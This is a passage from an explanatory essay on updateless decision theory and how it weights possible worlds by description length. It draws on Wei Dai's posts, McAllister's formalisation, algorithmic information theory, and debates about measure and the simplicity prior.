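# How updateless decision theory weights possible worlds by description length

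## Updateless decisions and description length: the background

Updateless decision theory (UDT) describes how an agent should choose when it does not know which of many possible worlds it lives in. In most accounts of rational choice, the agent starts with a probability for each possibility, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability). A UDT agent instead gives each possible world a weight at the outset, keeps those weights whatever it later sees, and picks the behaviour that does best by them across all the worlds.

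So it matters a good deal where the weights come from. A common proposal takes them from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Each possible world is represented as a program, and worlds with shorter programs get more weight. But some of the worlds contain the agent, so a full description of them has to include the agent's own decision-making, and it isn't obvious how much that should add to the length.

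### Dai's proposal of 2009

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm. Call the algorithm S. It has access to its own source code, and it receives a string of bits X that encodes all its memories and sensory data. It must return a string Y, and Y is the decision. (Nobody can settle which Y is right by running S and looking, because the problem is to work out what S ought to be in the first place.)

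Dai begins with the consequences of S returning Y on input X rather than some other string Z, at first considering only computations as mathematical objects. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will get Y back, and the rest of its run may then differ from what it would have been with Z. Dai calls these the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S. For example, a program might call a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S on the same input. Fixing the output of S also fixes the output of S′, so the choice affects that program too. The link can also be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

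To extend this to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. (He also allows the universe to be a mathematical object with S embedded in it, which leaves room for universes that no computer could simulate.) Preferences about the universe then become preferences about how a program runs. Dai says that translating the first faithfully into the second is a major open problem, and he doesn't try to solve it.

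An agent that is unsure which program its universe corresponds to needs preferences that cover all the candidates. Dai therefore builds S out of three parts:

- a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, each standing for one possible world;
- a utility function U, defined on vectors ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is an execution history of P1 (everything that happens when P1 runs), E2 is an execution history of P2, and so on;
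- a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the world programs would run if S returned a given output.

When S receives an input X, it considers each possible output Y. For each Y, it uses the mathematical intuition to assign a probability to every vector of histories, multiplies each probability by the utility of that vector, and adds up the products. It returns the Y with the largest total.

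The probabilities in this recipe represent the agent's uncertainty about mathematics, not about which world is real. Every program on the list has its own history, and if the programs are deterministic, S's behaviour settles each of those histories. The agent is uncertain only because it can't work out all the mathematics. With unlimited reasoning power, it would put probability 1 on a single vector for each choice. The post leaves open how to reason under this kind of uncertainty, and Dai describes using expected utility for it as a temporary placeholder. Uncertainty about which world is the agent's own has to go in the utility function, the only place left for it.

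### Choosing a whole policy

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, Tyrrell McAllister restated the proposal in what he called a more pedantic way, with a symbol for every part. In the original version, UDT1, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E). It gives the probability that the world programs run as the sequence of histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. Dai published a correction in February 2010, and the corrected theory is called UDT1.1.

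A small example shows why the theory needed agents to choose among plans that specify an output for every input. Suppose a world program calls the agent's program S twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2, and pays out only if the two answers differ. The answers can be A or B. An agent that receives input 1 and asks only whether A or B is the better output has no basis for choosing. It would have to know what it returns on input 2, but that choice depends in the same way on what it returns on input 1. An agent that chooses among plans will find one that works, such as "A on input 1, B on input 2".

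UDT1.1 chooses among plans. A policy f is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, and M now takes just two arguments, a policy and a sequence of histories. In McAllister's notation the value of a policy is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where the sum runs over all the sequences of histories the programs might produce, and for each f the probabilities M(f, E) add up to 1. The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest value. Then, when an input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

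The theory is updateless in the sense that X does not appear in the formula for EU(f). The agent uses an observation only to look up an entry in the policy, not to decide what the entries are. Finding the best policy this way requires a very large search. With two possible outputs and only twenty possible inputs, there are already 2^20 policies, a little over a million, so the formula is better read as a definition of the right answer than as a practical method for finding it.

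### Where the weights enter

There are no weights on worlds in McAllister's formula as it stands. They appear in a special case. Dai observes that if an agent's preferences about what happens in one program are independent of what happens in another, then a probability distribution over the programs, together with a separate utility function for each program, is enough to represent them. In symbols, U(E) breaks up into a sum of terms w_i u_i(E_i), where u_i scores the history of program P_i and w_i is a fixed number, the prior weight. Put that into the formula, collect the terms that belong to each program, and the value of a policy becomes

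$$EU(f) = \sum_i w_i\, EU_i(f)$$

where EU_i(f) is the expected utility of f in world i taken alone. The weights came in through U, and M has no effect on them.

Not every set of preferences has this form. For example, there might be two worlds, each with a library that may or may not survive, and an agent who wants at least one library to survive but doesn't care about a second. The agent's utility is 1 if any library survives and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum would have to value saving both libraries at 1 + 1 = 2, but the agent values it at 1, so no choice of weights can represent these preferences. The general formula can, but questions about "the weight of a world" only make sense in the separable case, which nearly all discussion of the weights assumes.

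### Bayesian predictions without updating

An agent that never updates can still learn, as one of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting any back, and before each draw the agent states a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so scores are never above zero and a confident mistake scores very low. The agent aims for the highest average total over the ten draws.

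Dai writes the set-up as a short program P(n), in which the whole number n encodes the order in which the ten balls are drawn, so n has 10! = 3,628,800 possible values. Each value gives one world program, so the agent faces that many worlds, all weighted equally. Before each draw, the program calls S with the list of colours drawn so far. That list is the input X, and the prediction is the output Y.

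Consider the input that consists of one red ball and nothing else. Half of the worlds, 1,814,400 of them, open with a red ball. In the other half S never receives this input, and whatever it would have returned makes no difference there. Those worlds add the same amount to the total for every candidate answer, so they drop out of the comparison. Of the worlds that do open with red, 806,400 have a red ball second and 1,008,000 have a white one. The part of the total that depends on the answer p is then

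$$806{,}400\,\log_2 p + 1{,}008{,}000\,\log_2(1-p)$$

which is largest at p = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. A Bayesian who watches one red ball leave the urn arrives at the same figure, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. What the Bayesian does in addition is to set the weight of the excluded worlds to zero and scale up the rest so that they sum to 1. Neither operation changes which p comes out on top, and so, as Dai says, there is no need for them.

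The same argument works for every other list of colours, and the best policy is always to return the share of red among the balls still in the urn. Dai prints one run, for n = 1,222,222, in which the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429 and the final score is −7.977, which is −log₂ 252. Five reds and five whites can be drawn in 252 different colour sequences, and every sequence gives this same score under the best policy, because the probabilities the agent gave to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. An agent that answered 0.5 every time would score −10.

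The match with Bayes holds in the urn problem because what S returns after one sequence of colours does not affect the score after any other. In problems where it does, the two methods can give different answers, as they do in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor pays the agent in one world according to what the agent would do in another.

All the worlds in the urn example have equal weight because the puzzle stipulates it. The 2009 post gives no rule for weighting the general list P1, P2, P3, …. Dai says that a probability distribution on programs can represent separable preferences, but he leaves open which distribution it should be. He does suggest that the list should be enormous. The physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse" is the hypothesis that every mathematical structure also exists physically, and Dai recommends it as the default setting for a general decision theory,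 arguing that nobody can rule it out. Infinitely many worlds can't all have the same positive weight, because the sum would be infinite, so the weights have to decrease somehow. Weighting by description length is one way to do this, but it is an addition to Dai's original proposal. The formula for EU(f) works just as well with any other weights that have a finite sum, at least as long as the utilities are bounded.

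### Measuring a description

A description has to be written in some language. In algorithmic information theory, the language comes from a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if given a suitable program. Programs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and a program's length is the number of bits in it.

The following definitions are standard, and *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) states them compactly. A description of a string x is any program that makes the machine output x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest such program. A string of a million zeros has a very short description ("write 0 a million times"). Most strings of a million bits have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. At most 2^(k+1) strings can have a complexity of k or less. K is not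 computable, meaning that no algorithm outputs K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x).

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine gets y for free. If y is x itself, all the program has to do is copy, and K(x|y) is a small constant. If y has nothing to do with x, then K(x|y) stays close to K(x). The two notions fit together in the chain rule. Up to a constant, the complexity of a pair is

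$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x, K(x))$$

or in words, to describe two things, describe the first and then whatever the second still needs once the first is available. (The extra K(x) in the condition is a technicality, but the rule is not exact up to a constant without it.) A world and an agent inside it are just such a pair, and if the two have structure in common, then describing them together costs less than describing them separately.

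K assumes that programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The "plain" complexity that Milovanov writes as C does not assume this, and the difference matters a great deal for weights. With self-delimiting programs, the machine can detect where a program stops without an end marker. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, describes a way to convert ordinary code into this form. The code's length goes in front of it, and in front of the length goes a run of 1s, one for each digit of the length, followed by a 0. With ordinary binary numerals, the five-bit code 10110 becomes 1110 101 10110, which is twelve bits. The overhead is proportionally tiny for long programs, and in general K exceeds plain complexity by at most roughly the logarithm of the plain complexity.

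### From lengths to weights

If coin flips determine the bits fed to the machine, the chance that the first L bits spell out a particular program of length L is 2^−L. Here are three self-delimiting programs on an imaginary machine, where x and z stand for two different outputs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | x |
| 01101 | 5 bits | 1/32 = 0.03125 | x |
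| 1100101110 | 10 bits | 1/1024 ≈ 0.00098 | z |

Every additional bit halves the weight, so the first program has 4 times the weight of the second and 128 times the weight of the third. The three weights add up to 161/1024, about 0.157. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^−L over any set of self-delimiting programs is at most 1. This is because a fraction 2^−L of all infinite sequences of coin flips begin with a given program of length L, and since no program is the beginning of another, no sequence begins with two different programs. The inequality can fail if programs don't have to be self-delimiting. There are 2^L strings of length L, so if all of them were valid programs, each length alone would contribute a total weight of 1.

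The universal prior is the distribution over outputs that this procedure generates. The weight of an output x, usually written m(x), is the sum of 2^−L over all the programs that output x. In the table, m(x) is at least 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. The weights of all outputs generally sum to less than 1, because some coin-flip sequences produce a program that runs forever and outputs nothing, so mathematicians call m a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution. The prior is called universal because, for any other semimeasure whose values an algorithm can approximate from below, there is a constant c > 0 such that m(x) is at least c times that semimeasure's value for every output x.

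For world histories that may never end, the theory uses a slightly different device, the monotone machine, which writes its output bit by bit and never erases anything. The weight of a finite stretch of history is the probability that the machine's output begins with it. Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction that Lang's article introduces, starts from these weights and updates them by Bayes' rule as more of the sequence appears. A UDT agent with the universal prior would use the same starting weights but not update them.

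### What two theorems guarantee

The numbers in the table are for one universal machine. The shortest program for x can have a different length on another machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x. This is because U can run an interpreter for V, so any program for V becomes a program for U with the interpreter in front. Milovanov builds a machine on which the interpreter is a run of d zeros. The machine passes whatever follows the zeros to a fixed standard machine, so complexity on the new machine is at most d bits higher than on the standard one.

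The theorem does not limit how large c can be. If c is 20 bits, changing machines can raise or lower a weight by a factor of about a million. Even 4 bits would be enough to change the order in the table. The complexities of x and z, which are 3 and 10, could be 7 and 6 on another machine, and then z would weigh more. The ratio of two weights depends on the difference between the lengths, so the constant can matter as much for long strings as for short ones, even though it has little effect on the ratio of two very long lengths.

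The second theorem, Leonid Levin's coding theorem, connects the total weight of an output with its shortest program. It states that −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant that is the same for all x. A string therefore can't get a large weight from many long programs without also having a short one. For example, if a string has about a million programs of 30 bits each, which give it a total weight of about 2^−10, then it must also have a program of about 10 bits, plus the constant. In the table, counting only the programs shown, the output with a total weight of 5/32 has a −log₂ weight of 2.68 and a shortest program of 3 bits.

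One direction of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program contributes one of the terms in the sum. To prove the other, we run all programs in parallel and keep a tally for each output. As the tally for x grows, we can assign x shorter codewords. This requires a procedure that can recognise when a program has output x, which exists when x is a finite string.

Lang points out that nobody can keep these tallies when the thing to describe is a function, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. He thinks the coding theorem probably fails for functions, though a quite different proof might still succeed. He argues this against several commenters who had assumed that shortest length and total weight must agree for functions as well. The warning bears on UDT because a UDT agent cares about how a world program's history would vary with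 the agent's policy, and that is a function. Two programs can produce the same history under the policy the agent adopts and different histories under another. This causes no difficulty if each program keeps its own weight. But if someone groups programs into "the same world" and adds up their weights, the coding theorem doesn't guarantee that the length of the shortest program gives a good estimate of the group's total weight.

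Keeping the programs separate, one can set the weight of each world program P_i to 2^−K(P_i), where K(P_i) is the length of the shortest description of the program's text. The value of a policy is then

$$EU(f) = \sum_i 2^{-K(P_i)}\, EU_i(f)$$

and the Kraft inequality ensures that the weights sum to at most 1, even if the list contains every program there is. The formula does presuppose that each P_i is a finished text. Dai's world programs call S, and a program with a bare call to S can be a great deal shorter than the same program with the code of S written out in full.

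## What the weight on a world means

The sum for EU(f) multiplies a policy's value in each world by a fixed weight. The result is the same whatever the weight represents, but the interpretation matters when arguing that one set of weights is better than another. A weight that represents a belief about the world can be false, while it's much less clear what could be wrong with one that represents a preference.

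Dai (2009) took up the question later that year in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which describes four interpretations he had considered or held and the problems he found with each.

### Four readings

On the most familiar view, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai assumed this in an earlier post but now has three objections. First, it seems arbitrary which world is real. Second, most possible worlds are lifeless, so anyone alive would have to be extraordinarily lucky. Third, nobody knows anything about the process that made one world real, so there is no basis for setting the weights.

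Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real, and that the weights are beliefs about which of them one is living in. An agent that hasn't observed anything yet has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another. That would call for equal weights, which can't add up to 1 if there are infinitely many worlds. Some commenters thought calculus offered a way around this, since a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 covers infinitely many points, and perhaps the possible worlds could be mapped onto that interval. Another commenter pointed out that the result depends on the mapping. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for example, then y = x² also ranges from 0 to 1, but it falls below 1/4 half of the time, so y is not uniform. To call a distribution over worlds uniform, one first has to choose a way of measuring distances between worlds, and that is no easier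 than choosing the weights.

The weight on a world might instead be the degree to which it is real. People who hold this view call that degree the world's "measure", or half-jokingly its "reality fluid". Dai makes the same complaints as he did about a single real world. It seems arbitrary which worlds get more of the fluid, and nobody has any information about how it was distributed. *Why Does Physics Exist?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, adds that a measure removes part of the appeal of saying that everything exists, which was that nobody had to explain why this universe exists and not some other. With a measure, one has to explain why it is that measure and not a different one.

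Finally, all possible worlds may be real, with the weights expressing how much the agent cares about each. Expected utility theory uses probabilities only to multiply utilities, so the mathematics allows them to be part of the agent's preferences. Caring more about some worlds than others still seems arbitrary, but Dai thinks this may be less of a problem here, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also describes this interpretation more pessimistically, as adding another hard problem to those already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

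Dai leans towards concern because he doesn't think any of the alternatives can remove the arbitrariness, and if some is unavoidable, it is least harmful in an agent's values. The weights an agent has before it observes anything should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information that a person could extract by inspecting them. The universal prior, for instance, reflects a choice of universal machine. One could object that people are never in total ignorance, since evolution has built useful information into their genes. Dai replies that we can trust an inherited prior only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating, in which case evolution also had a prior, and the same question arises about that one.

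A commenter asked whether any of this would change how a person behaves. Dai answered that the readings suggest different ways of looking for the right prior, and different decision theories. If the weights express how much someone cares about each world, setting them is a task for moral philosophy, as setting utility functions already is.

### Weight, utility and uncertainty about mathematics

The value of a policy depends on three kinds of number, two of which look like probabilities. Suppose a prize depends on a coin toss. If world programs are deterministic, the toss corresponds to two programs, one for heads and one for tails, and an agent that treats the coin as fair gives them equal weight.

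Now suppose the prize depends on whether the 10^30th decimal digit of π is even. π has the same digits in every world, so there is nothing to split this time. The agent just doesn't know this digit, and the 50% it gives to "even" comes from the mathematical intuition, McAllister's function M. Suppose a world has weight 0.8, and in it the agent wins a prize worth 10 units of utility if the digit is even. That world contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 to the total. An agent with enough computing power to discover that the digit is odd would replace the 0.5 with 0 but keep the weight of 0.8, which is the quantity Dai's four readings interpret.

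None of these numbers is a person's degree of belief after looking at the coin. One commenter on Dai's post imagined an altruist who sees tails but still cares about the people in the heads worlds, and asked what his near-certainty of tails could be if probabilities measure caring. The tentative answer in the thread was that such a probability also includes how much influence he has. This agrees with UDT, in which the heads worlds keep their full weight but, at least in ordinary problems, do not affect the decision, just as the excluded urns did not.

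An agent's choices don't reveal its weights and its utilities separately. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.8 on world A and 0.2 on world B might choose between a prize it values at 1 in A and a prize it values at 4 in B. The options come to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent is indifferent. A second agent that gives both worlds a weight of 0.5 and values each prize at 1.6 is also indifferent, because each option comes to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

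The match isn't confined to one choice. Multiply every utility in A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and every utility in B by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the two agents will agree about everything. In general,

$$w_i\,u_i = w'_i \left(\frac{w_i}{w'_i}\,u_i\right)$$

so as long as the new weights w′ are all positive, any change in them can be cancelled by a change in the utilities. One could even give every world a weight of 1 and let the utilities shrink as the programs get longer. Only the product affects choice.

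Something more is needed to fix the weights, and the usual candidate is a good that has the same value in every world. If a dollar were worth the same in A as in B, the rate at which an agent would trade dollars in one for dollars in the other would reveal the ratio of the weights. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) looks for such a good and has difficulty finding one. He wants to define a person's probability for an event as the odds at which the person would be indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. Bets in money don't work for this because ten dollars is worth very little under hyperinflation, so a person might turn down a bet on hyperinflation and still think it likely.

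He then tries bets on pleasant experiences and tests them on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Every time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p, decided by a random number generator. Her probability for heads is the value of p at which she has no preference between the two offers.

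If two chocolates that she eats and forgets are worth twice as much as one, then the offer on heads is worth 1/2 and the generator is worth p/2 + (1/2)(2p) = 3p/2. They are equal at p = 1/3. But she might think that going through an identical experience a second time adds nothing. Then only the chance of at least one chocolate counts, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} = \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1-(1-p)^2}{2}$$

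which gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Her "probability" that a fair coin landed heads depends on what she thinks repeated chocolate is worth.

The best unit Matolcsi finds is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for questions about rain or hyperinflation, but not for whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. He concludes that probabilities are a useful abstraction for everyday matters, given certain background assumptions, and that for stranger questions one should ask only which action leads to a better world. A commenter objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is are different ideas, even when they produce the same numbers.

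Matolcsi is right that choices can't determine a separate weight for each world when no good keeps its value from world to world, but an agent still needs to weigh worlds against each other. By his own account, a person who takes an umbrella helps the versions of himself in worlds where it rains and inconveniences the versions in worlds where it doesn't. He still needs some way to weigh the benefit against the inconvenience. UDT can do this with the products w_i u_i, whether or not anybody can separate them into a probability and a value.

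For some agents there aren't even products. One example was the agent who wanted at least one library to survive, and another is an agent who wants the worse-off of two worlds to be as well off as possible. If A contains a units of some good and B contains b units, this agent's utility is the smaller of a and b. When A has 1 unit and B has 4, an extra unit in A raises the utility by 1 and an extra unit in B doesn't change it, as though all the weight were on A. If the amounts are swapped, all the weight seems to be on B. With 2 units in each, adding one to either world alone is worthless, but adding one to both is worth 1. No fixed pair of weights fits all three cases, however one adjusts the utility scale within each world. The general version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can still represent such an agent, but the question of how much the agent cares about A has no answer.

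### The bet of December 2001

Eight years before UDT, Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, asked why it should matter to anyone which measure over universes is the true one. The post was on the everything-list, a mailing list for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist, where some members were arguing over which measure that was. One candidate was the Speed Prior, which favours universes that are quick to compute.

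Dai supposes that only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until a time T, when an experiment gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, someone offers a bet of $10 at even odds that the result will be "a". The standard advice is to accept, since the expected gain is 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. Dai points out that this advice assumes the bettor cares about universes in proportion to their measure. A bettor who cared only about B would refuse. Dai says this refusal could be rational even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0, because B would still have a "platonic existence" of some sort, and a person can care about that.

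The programmer Hal Finney defended objective measure. He argued that the probability of experiencing what happens in some part of the multiverse is proportional to that part's measure. Without this link, he said, a theory on which every universe exists would predict nothing. He compared Dai's bettor to someone in an ordinary single universe who cares only about what happens if an outcome with a 10% chance occurs, and bets accordingly. Finney granted that such a person may be rational "in a certain sense", but said he will lose most of the time.

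Dai thought the comparison failed. In a single universe, people who bet like that do badly and evolution eliminates them. In a multiverse, the man who cares about B does very well in B, Finney does well in A, and each does badly only in the world he doesn't care about. Finney answered that each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds "because that is what measure means". Dai replied that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see, so not observing a world is no reason to stop caring about it. He then proposed that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure over them. Measure is instead part of a person's utility function and represents how much that person cares about each universe. A person whose utility function used the Speed Prior, for example, should act as if large-scale quantum computers were impossible.

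Neither Finney nor Dai persuaded the other. Finney connects measure to experience by requiring measure to have the properties of subjective probability. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, but finds that getting the same result by counting duplicates of a world needs assumptions just as arbitrary. Dai can grant the requirement and still ask why his utility function should follow it, but he then has no explanation for why we see an orderly world. On Finney's theory, people should expect to see one, provided that orderly worlds have high measure. Without a measure, it's hard to say what anyone should expect. Years later, a commenter on Benya's LessWrong post *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) argued that most worlds must surely be complex and look it, so finding ourselves in a simple-looking one should be an enormous surprise. A defender of Dai's proposal can reply that "most"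 presupposes a measure on an infinite collection of worlds. That is a fair answer to the claim that a world like ours is improbable, but it doesn't explain why our world is orderly.

### Wishful thinking

If the weights express how much an agent cares about each world, it seems the agent could choose whichever weights it finds pleasant. A persistent critic raised this as an objection in the comments on Dai's 2009 post.

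1. There is no fact about which world is real, or about how real each one is.
2. So a set of weights can't be mistaken. It expresses only what an agent cares about.
3. A person is free to adopt any weights that aren't mistaken.
4. The weights that science seems to use, which favour simple worlds, allow all sorts of horrible things to happen. Weights concentrated on worlds where everything turns out well would be much nicer to have.
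5. So it would be irrational not to adopt the nicer weights.

The first reply in the thread was that this isn't the critic's actual prior, because he also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants to make them better. Another reply compared the proposal to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility. A lottery shows what is wrong with both. If a ticket costs $1 and has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million, buying it loses 90 cents on average by ordinary weights, but gains $999,999 if all the weight is on the winning worlds. A person deciding whether to switch weights has to use his current ones, and by those, switching would only make him buy a lot of losing tickets. The fourth step of the argument therefore gives him no reason to switch, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

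George Levy described a darker version in the 2001 thread. Someone who counts only the worlds in which he survives could buy a lottery ticket, arrange to die if it loses, and stop working. If he also counts what happens to his family, Levy noted, he should work overtime and buy life insurance.

The critic then objected that he wins by default in infinitely many worlds, so he has no reason to worry about the ones where winning is difficult. But a world in which every policy does equally well adds the same amount to EU(f) for every policy f, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. An agent with all its weight on such worlds would have no reason to prefer any action to any other. If it puts even a little weight on other worlds, its choice depends entirely on those.

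His other examples are harder. In some possible worlds, people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they have covered in red body paint. Actions do make a difference there, and only a low weight keeps such worlds from affecting what an agent should do. The critic found the preference for simple worlds "counterintuitive and alien to the human mind" and asked why he should share it. Dai thought that wishful thinking comes from a fault in how brains work, because evolution made it rewarding to anticipate good things even for bad reasons. He didn't believe that people start out with wishful weights and need an argument to move them to simple ones. As a test, he asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before, then you already care more about simple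 worlds.

The critic admitted that this was a good point, but he thought he had a better reason, which was that he remembered trying wishing when he was younger and it hadn't worked. That memory doesn't settle the question, because he would have the same memories in a world where wishes never work and in one where they start working tomorrow. Only the prior weights favour the first world over the second.

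So Dai's replies defeat the objection as an argument for changing one's weights. They don't show that a person who had wishful weights from the beginning would be making a mistake, and on this view he wouldn't be. There might be moral arguments that he ought to care differently, though Dai concedes that such arguments are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. Anyone who believes in a single real world can at least say that this person is wrong, though proving it is harder. Matolcsi imagines a friend who gives a 50% chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room, and observes that on some universal machine "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a short program.

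Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different worry with the mathematician Scott Garrabrant in the discussion under Benya's post. Garrabrant believed in a multiverse of all mathematical structures with no objective measure on it, and he weighted its worlds by simplicity because he cared more about the simpler ones. As Benya summarises this view, looking simple is no evidence that a world is simple, since a great many complex worlds look the same from inside. But if what happens in simple worlds matters more, it is still right to act as if the world were simple.

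Kokotajlo replied that any theory could be rescued in this way. Someone who believes that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and also that a teapot is orbiting between Mars and Jupiter, could say that he cares more about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain such a teapot. His actions would then make sense. Similarly, if society split over which simplicity prior to use and built a collider to find out, the losers could say that they must be in a more complicated world after all, and that they had never made a prediction. Garrabrant admitted that there was no objective difference between his case and the teapot case. He compared it to morality, saying that killing really is bad from his point of view and wouldn't stop being bad if he changed his mind. But he denied that he was favouring people in simple worlds. Treating infinitely many worlds equally requires some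 measure, and weighting by simplicity was the closest to equal treatment that he could find.

Kokotajlo's objection seems right, because fitting ordinary behaviour is no evidence for a theory if one can always choose values that make it fit. But the objection is weaker against someone who doesn't think that people choose their weights. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested that minds evolved a bias towards simple events in how they update their maps of the world, and that creatures with the opposite bias died out. He added that he was relying on the same bias when he preferred this explanation to one involving magic in a stranger world.

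Even people who accept that they care more about simple worlds may not care in proportion to 2^−K. Benya imagines that a bell rings and a voice tells every person on Earth that they live in a multiverse without a measure. Describing a world where that happens would take many extra bits. If the voice added only 100 bits, the world's weight would fall by a factor of about 10^30, and planning for it would gain almost nothing. Yet Benya thinks it is quite a good plan to act as though existence matters, and to keep investigating what it might be, until something like the voice is heard. Dai, commenting on the post, was wary of saying that people do or should care more about simpler worlds, and some other distribution of care seemed just as plausible to him. He thought that progress would depend on first understanding what it means for creatures like us, who have no built-in utility function, to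 have particular values.

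## Why shorter descriptions would get more weight

Given Dai's doubts about caring more for simpler worlds, anyone who wants weights of 2^−K needs an argument for them. Several exist, and some establish much more than others. The one that assumes least has almost nothing to do with description length. The others involve it but assume something about computation that not everyone accepts.

### Weights that have to fall

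If the weights of all the programs that describe possible worlds add up to 1, at most a million of them can weigh a millionth or more. Every program longer than the longest of these must weigh less than a millionth. The same reasoning applies to any other threshold above zero, so any weighting with a finite total has to favour short programs over sufficiently long ones.

But this reasoning works for a list of programs in any order, not only in order of length. If the list were shuffled at random, the same reasoning would be just as good a reason to favour the programs near the start.

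A finite total weight also allows long programs to outweigh short ones over any finite range. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and 1,022 shorter ones, not counting the empty string. An agent could give each ten-bit string a weight of 1/2048, give each shorter one 1/8192, and divide the remaining three-eighths or so among the longer ones. The weights would add up to 1, but each ten-bit program would have four times the weight of any shorter one. Even an agent that always gave shorter programs more weight wouldn't have to halve the weight with every bit. For programs of L bits, it could use weights proportional to 2^−L, so that ten extra bits cut a weight to about a thousandth, or to 4^−L, so that they cut it to about a millionth.

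### A ceiling on computable weights

Description length becomes relevant if the weights themselves have to be computable. Suppose a program of K(q) bits computes a distribution q over worlds. One way to describe a world x is to give that program first and then a codeword for x. A good code uses short codewords for likely worlds, and about −log₂ q(x) bits are enough for x. So K(x) is at most K(q) − log₂ q(x) + c, where c is a constant, and rearranging gives

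$$q(x) \le 2^{K(q)+c}\cdot 2^{-K(x)}$$

For example, if it takes 50 bits to describe q and we ignore c, a world with a complexity of 150 bits can't weigh more than 2^−100, or about 10^−30. An agent can make exceptions for a few complicated worlds it likes, but specifying them makes K(q) larger.

The inequality only sets an upper limit on the weight a computable distribution q can give each world, so q can give even the simplest world a weight of zero. The inequality does rule out any computable distribution that gives large weights to complicated worlds in general.

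In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber extends the result well beyond computable distributions. He assumes only that some program, which may run forever, produces better and better approximations to each probability. The program need not indicate how close its approximations are. Under this assumption, any universe without a short description is still very unlikely, though "description" has a correspondingly wider meaning.

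The same inequality, rearranged, shows that for each computable alternative q, 2^−K(x) is at least a fixed fraction of q(x), which is the property that makes the prior universal. This is the best-known argument for the prior, and it is very useful for prediction. Lang proves that if the world follows some computable probability law, the predictor's total expected error over an endless sequence is at most the negative logarithm of the law's prior weight. Even if that weight is tiny, the predictor makes a limited number of mistakes and then predicts well.

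This condition is less useful to a UDT agent than to a predictor. It requires only that each world's weight be at least a fixed fraction of the weight a rival gives it. That fraction can be small, so weights that satisfy the condition can still lead to the opposite choice. Suppose a rival gives world A a weight of 0.6 and world B 0.4, and the fraction is 1/100. Weights of 0.006 for A and 0.5 for B satisfy the condition. If an agent can save only one of two equally valuable worlds, it would save A under the rival's weights and B under the others. The prediction theorem also counts errors against one true sequence, which fits the view that a single world is real. But if the weights express how much an agent cares about each of many real worlds, there is no single true sequence to predict.

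The guarantee is also not specific to 2^−K. Lang observes that many other weightings of the hypotheses lead to the same predictive distribution up to a constant, and he concludes that the choice of 2^−K is "ultimately arbitrary". However, 2^−K is the largest, up to a constant, of all weightings that an algorithm can approximate from below, which gives it the best error bounds in that class. This advantage depends on restricting the class. Schmidhuber includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that no distribution dominates all the others if the class includes everything approximable in Schmidhuber's wide sense.

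### The Great Programmer

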